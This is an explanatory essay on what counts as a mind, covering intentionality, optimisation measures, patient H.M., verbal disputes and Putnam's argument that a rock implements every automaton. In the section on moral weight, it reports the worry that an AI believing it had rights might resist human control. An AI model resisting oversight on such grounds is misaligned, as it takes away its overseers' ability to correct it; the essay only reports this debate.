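In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Franz Brentano held that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and that no physical phenomenon is. For example, someone who judges or loves must judge or love something. On a definition based on this claim, a thing has a mind if and only if some of its states are directed at an object.

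This "aboutness" seems to be what perception, memory, belief and desire have in common. It also seems unlike ordinary physical relations, such as standing next to something, because a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, as when a child looks for a unicorn.

However, a map of Paris is about Paris and has no mind. The usual reply is that the map gets its meaning from the people who make and read it, whereas a mind's states are about things in their own right. The sentences in the non-inferring system may also get their meaning from the people who write and read them.

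A thermometer is harder to dismiss, because its mercury rises with the temperature whether or not anybody reads it. But thoughts can be mistaken, and correlation alone doesn't explain how. For example, the number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but if a bad year leaves no ring, the tree hasn't made a mistake about how old it is. The philosopher Fred Dretske therefore suggested in the 1980s that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. On this view, a faulty thermometer can be wrong because its makers gave it the function of indicating temperature, so its function is borrowed too.

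Natural selection can supply functions that nobody assigned. Dretske's example was a kind of bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards, so by following it the bacterium swims away from surface water, whose oxygen would kill it. If you hold a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up and die. If the function of its magnets is to show where the safe water is, the bacterium has made an error, whether or not any person interprets the magnets. Yet few people would say that it has a mind. One can also argue that the magnets' function is only to show the direction of the field, which they did correctly.

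Stricter definitions of representation exclude the bacterium. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) collects short answers to that question in the journal *Current Biology*. The philosopher Tim Bayne answers that a process is cognitive if it uses concepts, which a thinker must be able to recombine and to use when their objects are absent. Someone who can think that a lion wants to eat her must also be able to think that she wants to eat the lion, and to think about lions when none is near. Barbara Webb, who studies insects and robots, requires the ability to use a model. She would say that an animal knows what it is doing if it works out where a series of actions would lead, but not if it only picks the action with the highest stored value.

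These tests solve the problem of the bacterium by requiring something closer to inference, since working out where a series of actions would lead means drawing conclusions. The trivial-prior system does something similar when it calculates the chances for the monkey's urn, because it keeps a probability for every possible mixture of the balls it can't see. The example doesn't give enough detail to determine whether those numbers are about the urn in their own right or only because a programmer reads them that way.

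### Control

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, Vaniver defended treating minds as a kind of optimisation process, and described such a process as something like a closed control loop that takes in information, processes it and acts on the result.

An observer can test for control without knowing anything about a system's feelings or what its states mean. Another participant imagined a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips. If the observer puts a simple obstacle in its way and waits, the machine will get around the obstacle and make more paperclips, whereas a rock will do nothing similar.

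Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures this in bits. Possible outcomes are ranked by preference, and the optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the total number of outcomes to the number at least as good as the one the system achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and log₂(8/2) = 2. Putting ten shuffled cards in order takes about 22 bits, since only one of their 3,628,800 arrangements is in order.

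A participant in the 2013 thread objected that this makes everything an optimiser, because we can always say that a system preferred whatever it brought about. Yudkowsky answers, much as Dennett does about the lectern, that attributing a preference to a system has to help us predict something. He also requires that no simpler description predict it equally well. For example, if a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to does not improve our predictions.

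*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. The definition doesn't mention preferences. It depends on how well the process survives interference, whereas Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the result is. A program approaching the square root of two will still reach it if somebody overwrites its current guess, and a tree will often regrow from the base after being cut down. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because it doesn't return to its orbit after being knocked out of it. Nor is a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but doesn't move towards any small set of states.

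A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley does qualify as an optimising system, however, and Flint says that the vast majority of such systems contain no centralised mind. Natural selection, the counterexample from the 2013 thread, scores very highly on Yudkowsky's measure because it has produced eyes and wings, which random assembly would almost never produce. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure ignores the number of trials, which is enormous for natural selection.

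Vaniver answers the objection by saying that optimisation is necessary for a mind but not sufficient, which leaves open what else a mind must have. Flint describes a property that might help, which is how easily a small change gives the system a new target. Altering a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, whereas no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different valley. But a thermostat also has this property, since anyone can turn the dial.

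Control is probably not necessary either. A completely paralysed person still has a mind. Vaniver could say that such a person controls their own thoughts, for example by choosing to remember a song. This wouldn't cover the animal that feels pain and never learns, if we suppose that it can't even pull away from the fire. The participant who raised natural selection also thought that real minds contain much that has nothing to do with optimising the world. Vaniver wasn't confident about which parts of the brain serve no such purpose.

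Researchers who study optimisation are still looking for an exact definition of it. *Defining optimization*, a page on one group's wiki, calls this a core research problem.

### Which environments count

Another commenter in the thread pointed out that measuring optimisation power requires a prior over environments, and that anti-inductive minds optimise well in anti-inductive worlds. A betting game shows how much the choice of prior matters.

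Suppose a system wins a prize each time it guesses the colour of the next ball. In a *reversing* world, each ball has a 9/10 chance of being a different colour from the one before. In a *repeating* world, it has a 9/10 chance of being the same colour. An anti-inductive system that always bets on a change gets about 90 of 100 guesses right in the reversing world and about 10 in the repeating one. Someone guessing by coin toss would get 90 or more right about once in 65 million billion attempts, so the first score is worth about 56 bits. The second is worth almost nothing, because practically any guesser would do at least as well.

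A system that always bets on repetition gets the opposite results, so which of the two is the better optimiser depends on how much weight we give each world. A trivial-prior system that always bets on white averages about 50 correct bets in each world, which amounts to less than one bit.

A system that begins undecided between the two worlds and learns from the balls will do nearly as well in each world as the better specialist there, since a few draws usually show which world it is in. So the choice of weights matters much less for a flexible learner than for a system committed in advance. Even the learner would fail in a world that always produced the colour it had not guessed.

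We could settle the weights by asking only how well a system does in the real world. One participant took this approach to a related question, which systems are "sufficiently sane/intelligent", and counted anything effective enough in the real world to threaten their values. An anti-inductive AI fails this standard, but the participant accepted that a flu virus meets it. Someone replied with a question implying that the virus could not be taught mathematics.

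### A man who could not form new memories

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the inner temporal lobe from both sides of a 27-year-old man's brain. The patient, known as H.M., had epileptic seizures so severe that he couldn't work. The operation reduced the seizures, but afterwards he forgot events almost as soon as they happened.

*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes H.M.'s memory loss. Ten months after his family moved house, he had not learned the new address. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was, even if he had used it the day before. He read the same magazines again and again without finding them familiar. When Milner examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and had no memory of a conversation he had finished just before he came in.

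His intelligence was unaffected. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, although he scored only 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. Milner tested his perception, abstract thinking and reasoning and found nothing wrong. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, which examines some of his problems with language, reports that his IQ was still 112 in his early seventies.

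*The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) reports that H.M. could hold a three-digit number in mind for as long as 15 minutes by rehearsing it, but forgot the whole episode once something distracted him. He could also learn some things permanently. When Milner asked him to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, he improved over ten trials and kept the skill across three days, yet at the end he didn't remember having done the task before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* warns against concluding that such skills require no factual knowledge, because H.M. used the spoken instructions he received each time. With enough repetition he even learned some facts. In 1966 he drew an accurate floor plan of a house he had first lived in five years after the operation.

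Nobody had reason to doubt that H.M. had a mind, because he could follow an argument, hold a conversation and tell people what he wanted. He described his condition with some insight, saying that "every day is alone in itself". Some people have questioned whether anyone with so little memory can have a sense of self, but that question is about what his mind contained.

He also kept a good deal of control over his surroundings, but it was weak against disturbances, which Flint emphasizes. A distraction could end any project that depended on his remembering it. It was less likely to end a half-finished jigsaw, because the pieces on the table showed his progress.

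H.M.'s case shows that a person can lose most of the ability to form lasting memories without losing their mind. It is much weaker evidence about a system that has never learned anything, because H.M. had learned normally for 27 years and his childhood memories survived the operation. Even afterwards, he could use what somebody had just told him in his reply, whereas the trivial-prior system can't use what it has seen to predict the next ball even a second later.

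### Eleven answers about cognition

*What is cognition?* collects the views of eleven contributors who study perception, animal behaviour, brains and robots, and they disagree about what cognition is. Scientists therefore have no agreed definition that we could try using to decide which systems have minds.

Researchers also disagree about how learning relates to cognition. Nicky Clayton, who studies birds and children, contrasts cognitive processes with simple rules and associative learning. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf uses a broader definition that includes associative learning. The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky spent a month asking colleagues what they meant by "cognition". Some said that it requires learning, some that it requires stored models, and others simply that it isn't a reflex. Ölveczky suggests that neuroscientists seriously consider giving up the term.

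Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist, explains much of the disagreement by distinguishing two uses of the word "cognition". "Conservatives" use it for something like human reasoning, with beliefs, desires and usually awareness, while "liberals" use it for any useful information processing that scientists can model as computation. In one experiment, rooks dropped stones into a tube of water to bring a floating worm within reach. This is certainly cognition by the liberal standard, but Heyes thinks it is no more likely to involve reasoning than a rat's pressing a lever for food. She considers both uses legitimate and thinks problems arise when people confuse them.

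The eleven essays were invited, so they may not represent the field, and "cognition" does not mean exactly the same thing as "mind". But philosophers who have looked for a definition report similar difficulties. Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that current cognitive science gives no way to identify conditions met by all cognition and by nothing else. *Reframing cognition* finds that no existing definition reflects the biological basis of cognition, and offers a working definition that covers very simple organisms.

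In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner proposes that behaviour under cognitive control tends to show a cluster of typical properties. If minds are like this, a system might lack one of the properties and still have a mind, as H.M. did after he lost most of his ability to learn. A borderline case would have some of the properties but not others, and there might be no further fact about whether it has a mind.

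### The five cases compared

In the table below, *representation* means having states that are about something in their own right, and *control* means steering events towards a narrow range of outcomes. *Learning* means that observing some cases changes what the system expects in others. *Inference* means producing conclusions from what the system already holds.

Most of the entries for the three test systems are "undetermined" because the examples specify little beyond how these systems learn or infer. For example, a database that never draws a conclusion might also run a building's heating. The trivial-prior system infers if it works out the chances for the monkey's urn, but not if it only displays a fixed number. The anti-inductive system learns by this definition, although in most places what it learns will mislead it. The rock gets "no" for experience because hardly anyone thinks it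 has any. Even panpsychists, who believe that the basic constituents of matter have some simple form of experience, usually deny that a whole rock does.

| | Experience | Representation | Control | Learning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | No | No |
| Non-inferring system | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | No | No |
| Trivial-prior system | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | No | Undetermined |
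| Anti-inductive system | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Yes, in reverse | Yes |
| H.M. after the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but very limited | Yes |

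## Replacing the word "mind" with a description

The table comparing the rock, the three test systems and H.M. has columns for experience, representation, control, learning and inference, but none for "mind". If two people agreed on every entry for a system and still disagreed about whether it had a mind, it would be hard to say what they were disagreeing about. Yudkowsky and the philosopher David Chalmers recommend that people in this position stop using the word and see whether any disagreement remains.

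### Yudkowsky's ban

In the party game Taboo, a player has to get a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of five related words. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Yudkowsky recommends a similar exercise to people stuck in an argument. Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. If neither may use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate, Barry says that nobody hears anything, and they find that they agree.

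The exercise can also uncover disagreements. Two people might both call Socrates human, although one expects him to die if he drinks hemlock and the other expects him to survive. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that at least half of any group of futurists would agree that artificial intelligence was coming within thirty years. If they had to say what they expected to see without using words like "computers" or "think", their answers might be very different.

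Yudkowsky's ban is stricter than the one in the game because it also covers every short synonym and any new word invented to mean the same thing. Somebody who bars "free will" should also avoid "choose", "decide" and "responsible", and instead describe what an observer would see and what goes on inside the person being discussed. Yudkowsky prefers this to the usual advice to define one's terms, since a definition of "free will" would probably contain "choose".

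*Replace the Symbol with the Substance* (2008), the sequel, argues that the effort is worthwhile because people discard information about a thing when they categorize it, and some of that information may matter. A student who wants an "education" may count every lecture as part of one without noticing that they already knew the material. Similarly, someone who has decided that a system is a "mind" may assume, without checking, that it learns.

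### Chalmers's method of elimination

*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who understand the difference have no reason to go on arguing.

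Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. To find out whether a dispute is verbal, they can follow what he calls the *method of elimination*:

1. Bar the expression.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where the disagreement is not itself verbal and is part of the original one.
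3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it was, apart from some exceptions that involve very basic concepts.

Chalmers offers a rough test for whether one disagreement is part of another. If the parties came to agree that the sentence without the disputed word was true, they should also agree that the original sentence was true, and likewise if they agreed that it was false. Two people who argue about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife. But if they argue about whether Pluto is a planet, they may already agree about everything else, including its size and orbit.

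Chalmers uses subscripts to separate the meanings of a word in questions such as "What is freedom?" One person says freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of your choices. They call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and stop using the word "freedom" on its own. They can then ask whether freedom₁ is enough to make somebody morally responsible, which may be what they cared about from the start.

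Subscripts are the kind of new label that Yudkowsky forbids, but they do little harm here because each one stands for a definition that both people can see. A more important difference between the two methods is that Yudkowsky wants descriptions of behaviour and mechanisms, whereas Chalmers lets people use any words they have not barred, including "pain" and "wrong".

### Anna and Tom

Imagine a device that predicts draws by the rule of the opposite-colour urn. It counts reds and whites, displays a probability for the next ball and bets on the more likely colour. Anna says it is a mind, and Tom says it isn't. They agree to stop using the words "mind", "thinks", "believes" and "understands", and to write down what each would say instead.

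| Subject | Anna | Tom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Each draw changes its predictions | A long run of one colour makes its predictions worse | Each accepts what the other says |
| Outputs | After 100 reds it will have switched to betting on red | After 100 reds it will still bet on white | Tom is right |
| Experience | It may feel something | It feels nothing | They still disagree |
| Moral claims | Misleading it for fun may be wrong | Misleading it harms nobody | They still disagree |

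Before they banned any words, Anna said that the device learns and Tom said that it never learns, although both were describing the same arithmetic.

They did disagree about the outputs, and the formula settles that disagreement. After 100 reds and no whites, the device gives red a probability of 1/102. Anna might now give up her claim that the device is a mind, because she had assumed it would eventually learn to expect red. If Tom would also have called it a mind had it learned this, their disagreement about the outputs passes Chalmers's test, and their dispute was at least partly about how the device behaves. But suppose Anna keeps her claim.

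Anna and Tom already agree about the device's draws and wiring, so more evidence of either kind won't settle whether it feels anything. But they can find out whether their moral disagreement depends on that question. Tom asks Anna whether misleading the device would still be wrong if it felt nothing. If she says no, they disagree about how to treat the device only because they disagree about its experience. If she says yes, she has a further moral view that they can discuss directly.

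Chalmers stresses that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair of people and real for another. Nadia and Paul also argue about whether the device is a mind, but both are sure that it feels nothing and that nobody owes it anything. Nadia calls anything a mind if its observations change its predictions. Paul also requires that it would give up its way of predicting after enough failures. They call these two senses mind₁ and mind₂. Both accept that the device is a mind₁ but not a mind₂, so their dispute was wholly verbal.

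Paul might still ask which of the two is *really* a mind. Chalmers has heard this reply about other words and finds it hard to see what could depend on the answer. A survey could show how most English speakers use "mind", but it wouldn't tell Nadia and Paul anything more about the device. Cohnitz (2020) remarks in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response would seem to be to declare it over.

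### The case for barring "mind" in the 2013 thread

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, Tarleton doubted whether the strange systems should be called "minds", but predicted nothing about them that Hallquist would have denied.

The claim they both accepted is easy to state without the word "mind". For any argument, there could be a physical process that receives the argument and never produces its conclusion. A rock is enough to make this true, so it doesn't matter whether the anti-inductive system is a mind. Anyone who makes a stronger claim has to say which processes it covers, for example those that draw at least some conclusions from premises, so that others can check it.

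Barring the word "mind" also prevents a bad argument. One participant imagined someone who claims that every mind finds ice cream delicious and says that any exception can hardly be a mind. Without the word, this person could say only that everything that likes ice cream likes ice cream.

### Whether the replacements are any clearer

Anna might have described the device as "expecting white" and "trying to win". Tom would then have objected to "expecting" and "trying" for the same reasons he objected to "mind". Words such as "belief", "inference" and "goal" are as open to dispute as the word they are meant to replace.

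The participants in the 2013 thread ran into this difficulty with the word "moral", which one of them defined as "that which one should do". Somebody asked what "should" meant, and the answer was a complaint that repeatedly asking for definitions leads to an infinite regress. Another participant replied that the definition had failed because it hadn't reached a more fundamental level.

Yudkowsky shows how to replace disputed words step by step, using "sound" as his example. If people argue about "acoustic vibrations", they can say "pressure waves in a material medium", and if they argue about "wave", they can write down the wave equation. Similarly, instead of saying that the device expects white, Anna can say that it gives white a probability of 4/5. If Tom objects to "gives a probability", she can say that it adds one to the number of reds, divides by the number of draws plus two, and uses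 the result to choose its bets. They can stop once they apply all the remaining words to the same cases, even if those words aren't perfectly basic.

This works well because the device is simple. Nobody could follow a neuron-by-neuron description of a human brain, and even someone who could might still want to know whether the person thought it was going to rain. A participant in the thread similarly argued that people respond to words because the words are evidence of something, and that describing them only as sounds in the air leaves out the reason for the response. So people who discuss complicated systems will probably have to keep a word such as "inference" and agree on which physical processes it covers.

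### Bedrock concepts

Anna and Tom still disagree about whether the device feels anything. If they bar the word "feels", they can ask whether the device is conscious, or whether there is something it is like to be the device, but these are the same question in other words. If they bar all such expressions, they have no sentence left to disagree about, and the method of elimination would seem to show that their dispute was verbal.

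Chalmers thinks this would be a mistake and that Anna and Tom have run out of words. He imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". If its speakers barred that word, they could no longer say anything relevant to whether a man is tall, but they might still disagree about it. Running out of words in this way is the exception to the third step of his method.

He calls a dispute *bedrock* if it is real and no disagreement stated in other terms explains what is at issue. The concepts that give rise to such disputes are *bedrock concepts*, and he suggests that they include consciousness, the moral "ought" and perhaps existence. The concept of a car is not one of them, because if two people agree on everything else about a vehicle and still disagree about whether it is a car, their disagreement is surely about the word.

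The principle of charity, which Davidson and Lewis used to interpret strangers, is a poor guide to bedrock concepts. Suppose one well-informed community says that flies are conscious and another says that only humans are. A charitable interpreter would conclude that they mean different things by "conscious", because otherwise one community would be badly mistaken. Chalmers replies that they may share the same concept and that one of them may be badly mistaken.

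Yudkowsky's stricter rule leaves less room for such concepts. He replaces "auditory experience" with a description of a kind of processing in the human brain that takes in a series of mixed frequencies. Chalmers would object that Barry could accept this description and still wonder whether a creature that processed frequencies this way heard anything. Dennett, by contrast, thinks that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty, according to Chalmers. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers also says that Carnap had earlier tried to dissolve the whole mind–body problem as a verbal dispute.

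Chalmers admits he has no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock. Anna and Tom therefore can't use the method to find out whether they really disagree about experience. They would first have to decide whether Chalmers or Dennett is right, and philosophers still don't agree on that.

None of this gives them a reason to keep the word "mind", which seems to be more like "car" than like "conscious". If they agreed about how the device works, what if anything it feels and how people ought to treat it, but Anna still called it a mind and Tom didn't, they would be disagreeing about a word. They can stop using "mind" and still use "experience".

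### A word that supports predictions

Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, calls the whale a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. Chalmers treats Ishmael's disagreement with the biologist Linnaeus as a verbal dispute, since the two could agree on every fact about whales. But biologists had a good reason to group whales with the mammals. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can predict that it breathes air and feeds its young on milk. If "mind" also marks a real kind, whose members share many properties, then people who stop using the word lose a useful way to predict a system's other properties.

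One participant in the 2013 thread hoped to divide the possible minds "at the joints" and expected some of the resulting groups to be ones whose members would all accept certain arguments, at least in mathematics. One such group might be the minds that can function in a moderately complex environment. A commenter on *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* defended ordinary nouns in another way. The commenter argued that a baseball is an object made for a certain game, so it remains a baseball if the manufacturer changes the materials. People who had only descriptions would need a new one for every new model.

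However, people can say that a category is useful without naming it. They can say that animals that learn usually also draw conclusions, find several ways to get food and avoid injury. Biologists can test this claim about which properties occur together. If it is true, we can predict a good deal about an unfamiliar animal from knowing that it learns.

The test systems are unusual because these properties do *not* occur together in them. The trivial-prior system, for example, can infer but never learns. Someone who knew only that it was "a mind" would naturally but wrongly predict that it learns. The category is least reliable for the systems that made people argue about it. It works well enough for dogs and humans, and people can go back to using it for them when the argument is over.

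### A word with moral weight

Chalmers accepts that the choice of word sometimes matters a great deal. If a community counts an act as "torture", people's attitudes to it may change completely, even if they already knew every detail of what happened. The word "mind" has some of the same effect. A person who hears that a device updates two counts will probably not worry about it, but might worry if told it has a mind.

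Business Standard reported that the AI company Anthropic announced a ban in October 2026 on needless cruelty towards its models, although it was highly uncertain whether they have any moral status. A few weeks earlier, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, had argued in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs do not feel or suffer, and that people might be unable to control one that believed it had rights. He criticised Anthropic's approach again after the ban, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

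People who disagree about whether a model has a mind could accept the same description of how it computes its next word. That description wouldn't settle whether cruelty to the model is wrong, but they can discuss that without the word "mind". They can ask whether the model might suffer, what people should do while they are unsure, and whether training a model on text about its own possible rights makes it harder to control. Researchers could investigate the last question by experiment. If people argued only about whether the model has a mind, they might never separate that question from the moral ones.

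A description can mislead people too. Someone who describes an injured dog only as damaged tissue and nerve signals may find it easier to walk past the dog. Anyone who replaces a morally loaded word with a description should therefore state the moral claim separately.

Sometimes people can't bar the disputed word. In a Monty Python sketch that Chalmers mentions, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he has received only contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument. Similarly, if a law protected "minds", two lawyers who agreed on every fact about a machine might still need a court to decide whether it counted as one. Chalmers calls questions about what a word ought to mean "the ethics of terminology", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher C. S. Peirce. He regards these as real questions, whose answers may depend on people's purposes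 and values.

### Explication and eliminativism

The court would need what Carnap called an *explication*, which he described most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). To explicate a concept is to replace it, for some purpose, with a more exact one. The new concept should be reasonably similar to the old one, have clear rules for its use and allow people to state many general laws. It should also be as simple as those aims permit. Carnap's example was "fish", which once meant almost anything that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because they could make more generalisations about the animals it covered.

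Tabooing a word leaves people with a description, whereas explication gives them a better definition of it. Legislators who wanted to prevent cruelty could define a mind as anything that can suffer. Engineers who wanted to know which systems respond to evidence could define it as anything that changes its predictions in response to observations. The opposite-colour predictor is a mind by the engineers' definition but, if Tom is right, not by the legislators'. The two groups wouldn't be contradicting each other, because they would be using the word for different purposes.

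*Eliminativism* is a much bolder position than either. Albert and Barry stop saying "sound" without denying that there are sounds, whereas the philosopher Paul Churchland claimed in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981) that there are no beliefs or desires. He argued that people are using a theory when they explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires, and that the theory is a bad one because it tells us almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness and has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He expected neuroscientists to abandon it, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, a substance they once thought burning things gave off.

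If Churchland is right, neither the opposite-colour predictor nor Anna has beliefs. Anyone who also held that everything with a mind has beliefs would have to conclude that no human being has a mind. Critics often object that Churchland must believe his own theory to assert it. He replied that they were assuming the account of assertion he rejects, on which a person must believe whatever they sincerely assert.

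## When a physical process counts as inference

After Anna and Tom gave up the word "mind", they could still agree that their device adds one to a count and divides. That agreement is progress only if there is a fact about which physical things carry out which steps. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every program of a certain simple kind. If he is right, whether a system infers may be no more objective than whether it has a mind.

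### A rock that performs modus ponens

A *finite automaton* is a set of states with rules for which state follows which. We can describe the short program for modus ponens as one. When the program starts with "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet", it goes through four states and ends with "the street is wet" on its list.

Suppose someone leaves a rock in the morning sun and measures its temperature every minute. The example adapts one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*.

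| Time | Temperature of the rock | State of the program that we assign to it |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10.0 °C | Both premises are on the list |
| 9:01 | 10.1 °C | The program has selected the conditional |
| 9:02 | 10.2 °C | It has found the "if" part on the list |
| 9:03 | 10.3 °C | It has added "the street is wet" |

Each time the rock is in a state on the table, it moves to the state that the program requires next. If that is enough to run a program, the rock has performed modus ponens. If we had written "the street is dry" in the last row, the same changes in the rock would have counted as an invalid inference.

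Putnam's proof uses the complete physical state of an object. He argued that this state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from changing surroundings affect everything. Each step of the program can therefore be assigned a new physical state. If the program returns to an earlier state, that program state stands for several physical states. Putnam's example alternates between A and B for seven minutes, so "A" means being in any of the physical states of the first, third, fifth or seventh minute.

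Many philosophers and AI researchers have thought that anything running the right program would have a mind. On this view, if a rock runs every program, it has a mind. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind.

John Searle gave an informal version in 1990, when he said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. In a passage that the think tank IEET quotes, he added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that a brain runs. Searle thought that computation exists only relative to an observer who describes something as computing.

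The table is suspicious partly because whoever fills in the last row must already know what follows from the premises. The rock contributes only four different temperatures. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doubts that anyone can separate natural from unnatural states objectively enough to reject the table on the grounds that "the first, third, fifth or seventh minute" isn't a natural kind of state. He looks for the mistake elsewhere.

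### What the rock would have done

A program determines what happens on the actual run and what would have happened on others. Chalmers therefore requires a physical system to make the right transitions whenever it is in the relevant state, however it got there. If a cloud had covered the sun at 9:01, the rock would have cooled and never reached "the street is wet". The table also has no row for a run that starts with "it is snowing" and "if it is snowing, the school is closed", though the program would have handled these premises equally well. The rock matches one *trace* of the program, the series of states on a single run. Chalmers compares this to a videotape of his life, which could go through the same series of states as he did without thinking.

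He then shows that Putnam could easily meet this requirement. Suppose the rock contains a clock, such as a reliable sequence of radioactive decays, that runs regardless of outside conditions. Suppose it also has a dial, perhaps a scratch on its surface, that stays wherever somebody sets it. We assign the rain premises to one setting of the dial and the snow premises to another, and let the clock supply the later steps in each case. With enough settings, the rock goes through the correct sequence of states from every starting state of any automaton that receives no input.

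Automata without input are too simple to describe a reasoner, who may learn something new halfway through. But adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. Chalmers imagines a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives. If it also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it technically runs a program that tests whether each number is prime and outputs zero either way. Every history of inputs leaves a different record, so each stage of the supposed calculation always has a distinct physical state.

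He solves this by requiring separate parts. Suppose one part of our program holds one of ten sentences about the weather, and a second part holds one of a hundred conditionals, each linking one of the weather sentences to one of ten sentences about the street. In 100 of the 1,000 combinations, the weather sentence matches the "if" clause of the conditional, and the program must write the correct conclusion in a third part. In the other 900, it must write nothing there.

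To run this program, a rock would need a separate region for each place, and the third region would have to respond correctly to all 1,000 settings of the other two. The physical state we label "it is raining" has to work with each of the hundred conditionals, so we can no longer choose labels to suit a single run. Heat spreading through a rock doesn't depend on which conditional the neighbouring region is supposed to hold, so the rock fails. A computer passes because the program still draws the right conclusion when somebody changes one stored sentence and leaves the rest alone.

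### What critics say remains

Chalmers admits that his definition still counts some systems that it shouldn't. In a system with three parts, each part could copy the contents of all three at every step. Every part would then hold a full record of the past, and Putnam's method of choosing labels afterwards would work again. Such a system couldn't exist in practice, because it would triple in size at each step and reach about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks that it shouldn't count even in principle, but he leaves open which further condition would exclude it. His definition may also be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around and an item need not stay in one region.

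Some critics think more of the problem remains. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories like Chalmers's are compatible with a weaker result, that the laws of nature allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts something similar, since he would expect two minds if one computer ran two sufficiently advanced AI programs.

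Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the claim that over a limited period every open system goes through the trace of any given automaton. This matters if a mind requires only a trace. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose somebody blocks a connection in an idle part of a machine. The machine would now respond differently in some situations that never arise, but it is hard to believe that this could end an experience it was having.

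The puzzle is much less troubling for inference. Suppose two students write "12" under "7 + 5", one after adding and the other after copying from a neighbour. They differ largely in what they would have written if the question, or the neighbour's answer, had been different. So counterfactuals can help explain what it is to infer, even if they can't explain experience.

Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account* excludes the rock in another way. It requires a computing system to be a mechanism whose parts have functions, and one of the system's own functions must be to process something according to a rule that other materials could also carry out. A rock is excluded because its parts have no functions, and a heart because this kind of processing isn't one of its functions. The account also allows for miscalculation. If a worn gear makes a calculator show 13 for 7 plus 5, Chalmers's approach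 suggests that it has correctly computed some other function, whereas Piccinini can say that it has failed to add. The drawback is that what the parts are for depends on a designer or an evolutionary history, and not only on what the machine does now. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects to the requirement that the rule be independent of the material.

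These accounts disagree about borderline cases, but they all exclude the warming rock. So, at least in clear cases, there is a fact about whether something runs the program for modus ponens.

### Reading states as beliefs

A machine can move marks according to a rule without the marks representing rain or anything else. We need a further reason to say that its states are beliefs and that it changes them in response to evidence. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) worked out when this interpretation is at least consistent.

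Their *machine* is anything with internal states that may change when it receives an input. To interpret it, an observer chooses some hypotheses, says how likely each hypothesis makes each input, and assigns each state of the machine a probability for each hypothesis. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the new state's probabilities are the ones that Bayesian updating on that input would produce from the old state's probabilities.

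One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. Suppose we interpret it as inferring which of two coins someone is flipping, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time or one that lands heads 25 per cent of the time. When the counter is at zero, we assign a probability of 1/2 to the heads-heavy coin. Heads is three times as likely with that coin, so each head multiplies the odds in its favour by three and each tail divides them by three. The probability must therefore be 3/4 when the counter is at one and 9/10 when it is at two. If the next flip is tails, the counter goes back to one and the probability returns to 3/4, as it should. If we assigned 60 per cent to the counter at one instead, the interpretation would be inconsistent.

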